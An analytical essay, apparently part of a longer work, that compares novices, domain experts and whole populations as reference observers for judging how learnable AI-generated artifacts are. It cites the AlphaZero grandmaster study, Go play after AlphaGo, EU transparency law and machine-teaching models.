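A defender of the novice could reply that passes and failures should be treated differently. If novices can learn an artifact, nearly everyone can, which is worth knowing, but an artifact they can't learn may still be valuable to people with more training. This is a better reply than allowing more study time, because a novice who studies for long enough becomes an expert, so with a very generous budget the observer is no longer a novice.

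A novice observer works well when the score only labels a finished artifact, but badly when the score guides the system's search, because the search then discards artifacts the novice cannot learn. The system would drift towards artifacts that need no background knowledge, and the harder ones would never reach the people who could use them.

A second difficulty is that "novice" is vague. A ten-year-old, an electrician and a physicist are all novices in organic chemistry, but the physicist would probably learn it much faster than the child. *VISTA* (2026) compares an AI system with people on several visual tests, and the human reference differs widely between them. For ARC-AGI-3, the reference is members of the public. For GameWorld, it is the less experienced of two players, both graduate students in computer science. A third test used 106 people recruited online, who had two minutes per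 game, and a fourth used 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

Motivation varies as well. *H-ARC* (2024) reports an independent study of the first ARC puzzles in which more than 1,700 online workers received $10 each and a possible $1 bonus. ARC Prize later paid its testers more than ten times as much. Chollet and colleagues argue that such outside studies can't replace a baseline collected under consistent conditions, because they differ in participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces. Even with higher pay, some ARC-AGI-3 testers rushed through the games, and the foundation excluded their sessions.

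An evaluator can deal with most of this by listing what the novice is supposed to know, giving volunteers a short test beforehand and turning away anyone who knows much more or much less. The list has to be different for each field, and "a member of the public" is enough only where background makes little difference, as in the ARC puzzles.

The last objection, from research on teaching, is to the claim that whatever suits a novice suits everyone. In 2003 Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller described the "expertise reversal effect", in which material that helps beginners stops helping people who know the subject, and can even hold them back. In an experiment Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998, trade apprentices studied electrical wiring diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagrams included written explanations, but after further training, apprentices did better with the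 diagram alone. In a 2001 experiment by Kalyuga and colleagues, apprentices learned to write programs for relay circuits by studying worked solutions or by solving problems themselves. Worked solutions were better at first, but problem solving became better as the apprentices gained experience.

The usual explanation for this reversal is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Guidance supplies what a beginner lacks, but an expert has to spend effort reading it and matching it to what they already know. *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, pooled experiments and found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, while those with a lot did better with less.

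In the worked example, an expert was never slower than a novice. The expertise reversal effect means that an expert could take longer with an explanation written for novices than with a brief one. The expert would probably still learn the artifact within the limit, so most artifacts that pass with a novice would also pass with an expert. But the number of hours a novice needs would be a poor guide to how well the text serves an expert.

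The experiments changed the teaching material but not the subject matter, so one answer is to publish two explanations of each artifact, a full one for novices and a short one for experts. However, training a system on novice scores alone would not reward it for writing the short one.

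## The case for the domain expert

In the worked example, only the expert could learn the long proof without a tutor. People who favour the expert as reference observer expect the most valuable machine artifacts to resemble that proof. A system that surpasses people in chess, mathematics or molecular biology becomes interesting when it goes beyond what they know, and anyone who still has to learn what the field already knows will run out of time before reaching the new part. Evaluators who used any other observer would therefore fail the artifacts that add most to human knowledge.

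Experts are also the only people who can tell whether an artifact is new to everybody. To a novice, nearly everything in a field is new, including what its textbooks contain. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and its 37th move in the second game became famous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of the program's developers, explaining why. The move was a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an opponent's stone, which Go players learn from childhood to play only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but a beginner who didn't know the convention would have seen nothing odd. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at 1 in 10,000.

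An expert's score also depends more on the artifact itself, since most of the novice's hours in the worked example went on prerequisites.

### How the grandmaster study chose its concepts

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to teach experts something that only a machine knows. The researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives more detail about the players and the puzzles.

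Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because of an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A learner's *zone of proximal development* contains what the learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. Schut and colleagues suggest that knowledge unique to AlphaZero may fall within this zone for the very best players. Nobody had words for this knowledge yet, so they also relied on the players' ability to work out general ideas from examples. They tested no weaker players, so it remains a hypothesis that only top grandmasters are close enough to learn it. They acknowledge that other players might need a different kind of teaching.

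To find the ideas, they used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. The program looks ahead through many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred continuation with a rejected one and looked for a pattern in the neural network's internal activity that separated the two. They represent the pattern as a list of numbers $v$, which solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

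Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the preferred continuation, $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in the rejected one, and $T$ is the number of moves Schut and colleagues compare. The constraint requires the pattern to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation at every step. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps the pattern simple by setting most of them to zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues call each such pattern a concept.

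Most of the concepts were useless or familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an older, weaker copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. Copies trained on a concept's positions improved much more than copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The weaker copy served as a proxy observer, and the 2023 version of the paper warns that what an AI system can learn may differ from what a person can.

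The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas the program learned late in training. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from activity patterns typical of AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns typical of grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. This is a reasonable test of whether an idea is missing from recorded games, but it can't establish that no grandmaster has ever thought of it.

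### Before, during and after

Each concept came with a set of chess positions, which Schut and colleagues call puzzles. The correct answer to a puzzle was AlphaZero's move. The study had three phases.

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's move and its main continuations.
3. The grandmaster solved four new puzzles for each concept.

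Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together, and they gave no explanation in words. They report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first-phase puzzles twice, so three players worked on about 24 different positions and the fourth on about 32.

The 2023 version thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for participating, but the published scores are anonymous. Three of the four were rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, which puts them in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players.

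| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

In the last row, 7 of 15 is probably a misprint for 7 of 16. A rise from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 would be 9 points, while a rise to 7 of 16 would be the reported 6. The 2023 version gives this player's final score as 44%, which also fits 7 of 16.

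One of the concepts combines better piece placement with moves that provoke weaknesses. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

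The 2023 version also describes a failure, in which a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying a concept, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The concept involved giving up material to gain space and activity. Schut and colleagues think the player may have needed more examples.

### What four players can and cannot show

The players worked without a computer's help, and the final puzzles were new to them, so the design comes close to the unaided transfer test that a learnability score requires.

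Schut and colleagues report no control group. The players may have scored better in the final phase partly because the first two phases had made them alert to strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters who spent the same time on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown whether this happened. The final puzzles could also have been easier by chance, since each concept had only four.

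The four players together solved 13 puzzles before study and 24 afterwards. Five of the 11 puzzles gained came from one grandmaster, who had solved none before study and so could not have done worse.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error does not fit their own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. No set of whole-number changes that fits those counts and totals 11 puzzles has a standard error below about 0.3, which would put the average gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time.

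The study by Schut and colleagues offers decent evidence that some very strong players can pick up some ideas from a superhuman program by studying a few examples. They call it a proof of concept and ask for a larger study. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the filters had already discarded nearly all of them. It also can't show whether a poor result came from a hard concept or a struggling player, because each player studied different concepts.

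### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data. Professionals have played thousands of recorded games since superhuman programs appeared, and they play them without a computer's help.

In a 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Professionals made better decisions after such programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, ones that had not appeared in earlier games, and *Computers and chess masters* reports that novelty in this period was associated with better decisions.

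*Computers and chess masters* also summarises work by Choi and colleagues on when players' decisions improved. Decision quality stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program built on the new methods came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

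Human players' moves also came to resemble the machine's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, would have made the same move. Agreement rose steeply from 2017. Silver gives the example of joseki, the established sequences that players follow in the corners of the board. During its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the human joseki and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says top players now study and use the program's versions, although he is describing the influence of a system he helped develop.

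Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at how professionals play instead of how well. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on one another. For each position, KataGo estimates which player will end up owning each point. Cerioli and colleagues then add a stone at a random empty point and record how the estimates change. They do this several times and link the groups of stones and contested areas whose prospects change together. The strength of the link between areas $i$ and $j$ is

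$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\big|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}.$$

In this formula, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the areas and $L_0$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. $\Delta_i$ is the change in the expected ownership of area $i$, and the bar denotes an average over the random stones. $E_i$ depends on how many empty points the area contains or touches, and 19 is the width of the board. The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these links, and it grows when many areas are strongly linked. To compare periods, Cerioli and colleagues add up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

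The sample consists of roughly 1,800 games between top professionals from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period. The games come from major international tournaments and Japanese title matches with long thinking times. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, increased from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level since.

The increase began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with Crazy Stone, a program from around 2006 that chose moves by simulating many possible continuations. That explanation seems weak to me because no program beat a top professional until 2016, so professionals in 2008 could presumably learn more from each other than from any machine. Something else may have started the increase, and AlphaGo may have sped it up.

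Cerioli and colleagues rule out the possibility that tension rises simply because players get stronger. In games from 2018 and 2019 by players from beginners to the highest amateur ranks, stronger players' games had less tension. Beginners create tension by fighting over every nearby stone. But professionals have not copied the machines in every respect. They now play slightly closer to the previous move than before 2016 and touch enemy stones more often, whereas programs in computer tournaments do the opposite.

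The paper's title also claims more than its evidence supports. Cerioli and colleagues found that in close positions, professionals since 2016 have made serious mistakes on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for the tournament programs. They give no such figure for professionals before 2016. Their data show that professionals now play more complicated positions, but not that they play them better than earlier professionals would have.

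### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

None of these trends proves that professionals learned from machines. Between 2010 and 2020, some older professionals retired, younger ones replaced them, and training methods and opponents changed. If the new generation was going to be stronger anyway, its games would look better after 2017 even without AlphaGo.

A second difficulty is that professionals can memorise a program's recommended openings without understanding why the moves work. Their moves would then match the program's more often, and a program would rate their play more highly. Better play in the middle of the game, where memorised sequences run out, would be stronger evidence of understanding than better openings.

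A comparison group helps with the first difficulty. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin and colleagues, on Go players who were serving in the Korean army and had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. The soldiers did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is the best reason to believe that the programs caused part of the improvement. However, the study was not a randomised experiment, and the soldiers may have had less time to practise or fewer strong opponents.

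### Did amateurs improve as well?

If what experts learn spreads to other players, an expert score is useful to far more people than the experts themselves. Good data on this are hard to find. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, writes that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with AI tutors, but this is a general remark rather than a measurement. Cerioli and colleagues have amateur games at every level, but all date from 2018 and 2019, so there is no earlier period to compare them with.

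Even a clear improvement among amateurs would be hard to interpret, because amateurs can use the same free programs as professionals and might have learned directly from the machine. To test whether what experts learn spreads to amateurs, a researcher could look for ideas that appear in professional games before amateur ones, and check whether they spread faster when a professional has written or lectured about them.

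### Experts are few, and many share a tradition

The most obvious objection to using experts as observers is that few people know enough, they have little time, and each can study only a few artifacts. Schut and colleagues gave their players different concepts to avoid overburdening them, and did not publish the players' individual answers, to protect their privacy. Because there are so few people at the top of a field, other researchers will often be unable to replicate a result.

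Suppose a control group solves 25% of the final puzzles and a taught group solves 46%, the four grandmasters' scores before and after study. If each player attempts 12 puzzles and every answer is independent, a study needs roughly seven players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if practice alone accounts for half of the gain, the control group would solve about 35%, and the study would need nearly 30 players in each group, which is more world champions than anyone could recruit.

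One reply is to use less rare experts. Many more people are chess masters than world champions, and masters may be strong enough to learn the same ideas. The 2023 version notes that the grandmasters' gains did not follow their ratings, though four players are too few to show whether the two are related. Evaluators could also test experts on a small sample of artifacts and check how well a cheaper proxy observer predicts their results.

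The next objection is that years of training can make it harder for experts to learn from a machine. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that in 2017, after losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo, the top-ranked player Ke Jie said computers had shown thousands of years of human tactics to be "completely wrong". Schut and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in chess. Players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get their king to safety, but AlphaZero often has other priorities. In the final phase of the study, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies. A panel of experts trained in the same principles might therefore unanimously reject a good artifact.

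The remedy is to test what experts can do after studying an artifact instead of asking whether they approve of it. A strange strategy that wins games will then pass, whatever the experts first thought of it. This works well in Go and chess, where a result or a strong engine can settle who was right. In fields such as history or architecture, the experts' judgement may be the only standard, so choosing people from different schools of thought would matter more. Experts can also change their minds. Silver says that move 37 is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

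### What experts misjudge about beginners

Experts are often poor judges of what other people will find hard. In a study published in 2000, Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger asked 105 mathematics teachers, from elementary to high school, to rank problems by how difficult students would find them. Some problems were written as stories or sentences and others as equations. The teachers tended to expect the equations to be easier, but students new to algebra did better on the problems in words, which they could often solve with informal methods such as working backwards.

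High school teachers, who had the most training in mathematics, made the worst predictions, and middle school teachers made the best. Nathan and Koedinger call this the *expert blind spot*. People who have used symbols fluently for years overestimate how accessible they are to beginners.

This is a strong objection to asking experts whether an artifact is learnable for others. It is much weaker when the experts themselves study the artifact and take the test, because then nobody has to guess. Their score shouldn't be read as a prediction about anyone else.

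The blind spot still matters when experts teach others what they have learned. An expert may leave out the step a beginner needs most, and the expertise reversal effect suggests that an explanation that suits an expert may work poorly for a beginner. The middle school teachers' better predictions suggest that regular contact with learners helps. An organisation that wants machine discoveries to spread might therefore ask an experienced teacher of beginners to write the explanation, even if a stronger researcher understood the discovery first.

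### Stronger play, less variety

Learning from the same machine can make experts more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite *The dual edges of AI: Advancing knowledge while reducing diversity* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that Go players have converged on fewer patterns. They also cite Beheim's finding that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that novel moves became more common, because novelty is measured against past moves and diversity is measured across players. If professionals who used to choose among ten openings all switched to the same two new ones, their play would be both more novel and less varied.

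Some of the loss of variety may be harmless. In many positions a few moves are simply better than the rest, so stronger players will agree more often. Similarly, doctors shouldn't keep using a worse treatment for the sake of variety. The harm comes from losing ideas that the machine undervalues. KataGo misjudged the ring attack for years, and players who had learned all their Go from KataGo might misjudge it too.

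A learnability score counts only what the experts gain, so ten experts who all learn the same strategy and abandon their own would score as well as ten who add it to what they already know. An evaluator could detect the loss by counting the different good solutions the group finds before and after studying the artifacts, and reporting any drop next to the score.

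## The case for the whole population

Machine artifacts affect many people who never study them. A lender may use a program to decide who gets credit, and a hospital may adopt a treatment that an AI system designed. People who favour the whole population as reference observer argue that a learnability score should represent everyone the artifacts affect, including the many who are neither novices nor experts.

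A score for one kind of person also doesn't reflect changes in the share of people who can learn something. In the worked example, 30% of the invented population could learn method B within 20 hours. If schools began to teach the four ideas behind B and half of the novices became intermediates, that share would rise to 65%. Neither the novice's score nor the expert's would change, because the novice would still fail B and the expert would still pass it. The same problem applies to the gap that Kim and colleagues fear between experts and lay people, which an evaluator can measure only by scoring both groups.

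A population can also hold more knowledge than any of its members. Hughes and colleagues attribute the open-endedness of human technology partly to our ability to compress knowledge to fit our collective memory. Their forgetful Wikipedia reader eventually runs out of memory, but a thousand readers could divide the articles among them.

### Four ways to score a population

"The whole population" can mean at least four different observers.

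- The average person, whose result is the mean of everyone's results.
- The share of people who can learn the artifact within the study budget.
- The slowest tenth, whose results show how the artifact treats the people who struggle most with it.
- A group profile, which reports the share separately for each group, for example by age, schooling or first language.

These can disagree even about the same ten people. Suppose a machine discovery comes with three explanations: a summary, a course and a workbook. Seven of the ten people read them in their first language and three in a second language. Each person has 20 hours. All the figures are invented.

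| Explanation | Hours needed | Average | Finish in 20 hours | Slowest person | First-language readers who finish | Second-language readers who finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | seven need 2, three need 30 | 10.4 | 7 of 10 | 30 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Course | nine need 18, one needs 60 | 22.2 | 9 of 10 | 60 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| Workbook | five need 19, five need 24 | 21.5 | 5 of 10 | 24 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

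The summary has the best average, the course reaches the most people, and the workbook is best for the slowest person. The course fails on average hours although most people finish in time, as with the research institute in the worked example. Only the profile shows that the summary excludes every second-language reader.

The share of the population that can learn an artifact seems to me the best single number, because it counts people. The score of the slowest tenth is harder to interpret. A low score matters more if the same people are always at the bottom, but the group changes from one artifact to the next, since someone who struggles with chess may be quick at biology.

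### Why the average learner may resemble nobody

An average can misrepresent how people learn as well as how much they learn. Suppose five people practise a task that depends on one rule. Each scores 20% until they discover the rule and 100% from then on. A different person discovers it in each of the first five sessions.

| Session | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
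|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 52 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 68 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each session raises one learner's score by 80 points and leaves the others unchanged, so the average climbs by 16 points, passing through 52, 68 and 84, which no learner ever scores. An evaluator who saw only the averages might expect one more session to give each learner 16 points.

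In general, if everyone jumps from score $a$ to score $b$, the average in session $s$ is

$$\bar p(s) = a + (b-a)\,F(s),$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of people who have jumped by then. The shape of the curve therefore describes when people made the discovery and says nothing about how any of them learned. With 16 people, if eight jump in the first session, four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth, the average rises by 40, 20, 10 and 5 points. That looks like the gradual slowing of a typical learner.

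Psychologists have long warned about this. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces the concern to Krechevsky in the 1930s, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve. *One Giant Leap* concerns tasks in which people sort items by a hidden rule. People may find the rule suddenly and at different times, so an average score mixes those who have it with those who don't. People presumably also learn suddenly when a machine discovery fits in one sentence, as the early-loss strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' networks does.

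Learning isn't always abrupt. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* sorted eight climbers' learning curves for smoothness of movement. Four climbers improved steadily, two or three suddenly, and one not at all. Averaging distorts gradual learning too. If two people start with 100 errors each, and one removes half of their remaining errors in every session while the other removes 10%, each improves at a constant rate. But their average falls by 30% in the first session and by only about 10% in the tenth, because by then nearly all the remaining errors belong to the slower person.

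This matters for proxy observers because developers may fit them to averages, and a model could match an average learning curve perfectly without behaving like any of the people it averages. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* compares computer models with people learning to recognise objects, mainly using curves averaged over many people. The researchers deliberately left individual differences out of the models, although they found a subgroup who learned significantly better than the rest.

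The usual remedy is to plot each person's scores separately, as *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* recommends. An evaluator can also align everyone's scores at the session where they first passed, which makes sudden jumps visible. A lucky pass can look like a jump, so requiring two passes in a row is safer.

Prerequisites are another possible cause of jumps. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models a learner as a set of known concepts and a set of rules for which concepts unlock which others. A lesson on a concept whose prerequisites are missing is noise to that learner, and rephrasing it doesn't help. When the target is known, the chance of completing the teaching is zero until there is time for every prerequisite step, and then it can jump to one.

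As a result, dividing teaching equally can waste it. If three people each need ten lessons to reach an artifact and the teacher has only 18, giving each person six would leave all three short, while giving one person ten would let that person reach it. An evaluator who scores by the share of people who reach the artifact would prefer the second plan, although it gives the others very little.

### The observers that EU law has built

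EU law obliges companies to explain certain things to people with very different levels of knowledge, so lawyers have had to decide whose understanding counts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to give people intelligible information about how they use personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of data protection authorities, interpreted "intelligible" in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) to mean that "an average member of the intended audience" should understand the information. It expects a company to use what it knows about its customers, so a company that collects data on professionals may assume more understanding than one that collects data on children.

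The Working Party treats children separately. If a company targets children, or should know that many of them use its service, its vocabulary, tone and style must suit them. A parent's consent does not remove the child's own right to an explanation. Companies must also consider customers with disabilities and others who may have difficulty getting information.

This standard leaves out many people in a mixed audience. If knowledge is spread evenly around the average, nearly half of the readers know less than the average member, and the text may fail them. The standard also doesn't require testing, though companies that are unsure whether people will understand may use reader panels or readability tests. IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, a commentary from a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the final version seems to simplify what the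 draft expected of companies on this point.

Consumer law uses a similar figure. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts judge advertising and sales methods by their likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. According to the directive's introduction, this is not a statistical test, and judges must decide for themselves how such a person would react. The average consumer is therefore partly a standard of conduct. A court might expect the average consumer to read the small print even if a survey showed that most shoppers never do.

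The directive has a separate rule for clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would affect only such a group, the court judges the practice by its effect on the group's average member. This rule protects many people whom the general standard would miss, but not someone whose difficulty is temporary or invisible, such as a shopper who has just lost a relative.

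In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a single affected person, a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

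An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the company should give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice held instead that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its procedure even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

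Suppose CK learned that she would have passed with a different address. She could then predict the effect of moving, which resembles the prediction in the definition of learnability. But she couldn't predict the effect of anything else, so one such example would be a weak transfer test.

The ruling leaves unclear how much CK's own abilities matter. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the judges, argued in his opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union that companies need not disclose technical details that people without special expertise can't understand. Elsewhere in the opinion he describes these as details the affected person could not understand. If CK had been a statistician, a company could have withheld the formula from her under the first wording but not so easily under the second.

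An observer who represents only the affected person also leaves out people who could check the system on her behalf. The Court partly makes up for this by requiring the company to show the material to the competent authority or court if it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. That authority or court then decides how much CK may see.

### What it costs to teach a mixed group

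In *machine teaching*, a branch of computer science, researchers look for the smallest set of examples that will teach something to a learner whose learning method the teacher knows. When one set of examples has to serve several learners, the teacher has to decide whose error counts. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives two options, which we can write in simplified form as

$$\min_D\ \max_\lambda\ R_\lambda(D) + \eta\, C(D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_D\ \int f(\lambda)\, R_\lambda(D)\, d\lambda + \eta\, C(D).$$

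In both formulas, $D$ is the set of examples, $R_\lambda(D)$ is the error that student $\lambda$ still makes after seeing it, $C(D)$ is the cost of teaching, and $\eta$ sets how much that cost matters. The left formula minimises the error of the worst-off student. The right formula minimises the average error, weighting each type of student by $f(\lambda)$.

Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, work out the cost of protecting the worst-off student in two simple cases. In one, students learn an average, such as the weight of a machine part, from examples. Each student starts with a guess $\mu_0$ and treats it as if it were worth $k$ examples. After seeing $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the student's estimate is

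$$\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n + k\mu_0}{n + k}.$$

Suppose the true weight is 100 grams, $k$ is 4, and an estimate within 1 gram is good enough. A teacher with one student needs only one example, because the teacher can choose an exaggerated weight. A student who starts at 90 sees an example of 140 and ends up at (140 + 4 × 90)/5 = 100. A student who starts at 110 needs an example of 60.

If the teacher has to give both students the same examples, exaggeration that helps one harms the other. Every example moves both estimates in the same way, so the distance between the students shrinks only as their original guesses lose weight. After $n$ examples, the distance is 20 × 4/(n + 4) grams. Both students can be within 1 gram of the truth only if this distance is at most 2 grams, which takes 36 examples. The general result is

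$$n = k\left(\frac{\text{spread}}{2 \times \text{tolerance}} - 1\right),$$

rounded up to a whole number and with a minimum of one, unless everyone is already close enough. The spread is the difference between the lowest and highest starting guesses.

The cost depends on the distance between the two students whose starting guesses differ most, not on the number of students. Adding a thousand students with guesses between 90 and 110 would leave the cost at 36, but adding one student who starts at 130 would raise it to 76. That student isn't slow, since one example would be enough in a private lesson.

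Dividing the class can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Students whose guesses lie within 2.5 grams of each other can share one example, so eight sections with one example each would cover everyone from 90 to 110 grams. In their other case, Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 students who learn the slope of a line and differ in how cautiously they respond to data. Teaching the whole class together took 45 examples, teaching 12 well-chosen sections took 12, and teaching each student separately would have taken 1,000. Random sections worked poorly because each contained nearly the full range of students and needed about as many examples as the whole class.

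They also mention a teacher who gives up on a small fraction of students, which they call ethically questionable but say sometimes happens. In the weight example, ignoring the student who starts at 130 cuts the cost from 76 to 36. A score that requires only 95% of people to succeed also allows some people to be ignored, so an evaluator who uses one should check who the other 5% are.

Other models give different costs. Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, consider students who differ in both their starting point and their learning rate. The number of examples their method needs is at most proportional to

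$$\min\{d, N\}\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of students, $d$ is the number of dimensions of what they learn, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Beyond $d$ students, a larger class adds nothing to this bound. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) is less encouraging. Its learners work out a goal by watching someone pursue it, and for some pairs of learners, a shared demonstration leaves an error that the teacher can't make as small as they like. Its solution is to show the whole class whatever suits everyone and to show the rest individually.

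In Taşkesen's model, teaching a mixed group is difficult because learners need lessons in different orders. Suppose two learners know how to count and want to learn multiplication, which requires addition and the idea of objects arranged in rows. One can understand rows only after addition, and the other can understand addition only after rows. Each needs three private lessons, but a shared course needs four: addition, rows, addition again, then multiplication. Addition has to be repeated because the second learner can't understand it the first time. With more types of learner, a shared course can be slower than private teaching by a factor proportional to the number of types.

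Zhu and colleagues warn that real students can't be reduced to equations this simple. Still, the models give a good reason to state whether a population score assumes one explanation for everyone or several, because a machine strategy that looks hard to teach to a mixed public might need only a few different explanations.

### Whose taste does a language-model judge represent?

A language model is much cheaper than a panel drawn from the whole population. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using one to choose tasks for AI agents that keep learning new skills. An agent may have more learnable tasks available than are worth doing, and "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define well enough to measure. *OMNI* instead relies on what the model has supposedly learned in training about what people find interesting.

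*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check. After one model invents a task, the system finds the most similar tasks in its archive. A model then compares the new task with these and decides whether it is interesting, much as a researcher checks the literature before publishing an idea.

"Human notions" of what is interesting are hard to reduce to one verdict. Hughes and colleagues' definition treats what is interesting as part of the observer's loss, and they point out that different observers find different things interesting. A single model acting as judge applies one taste on behalf of everybody. That taste doesn't come from a deliberately chosen sample of people, and it presumably gives more weight to people who write a lot online and to whatever the developer rewarded in later training.

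Even a judge that always identified the majority view would represent the population badly. Suppose 60% of people prefer puzzles about shapes and 40% prefer puzzles about words. If a search followed this judge for 100 choices, it would choose a shape puzzle each time and leave the other 40% without any of the puzzles they prefer.

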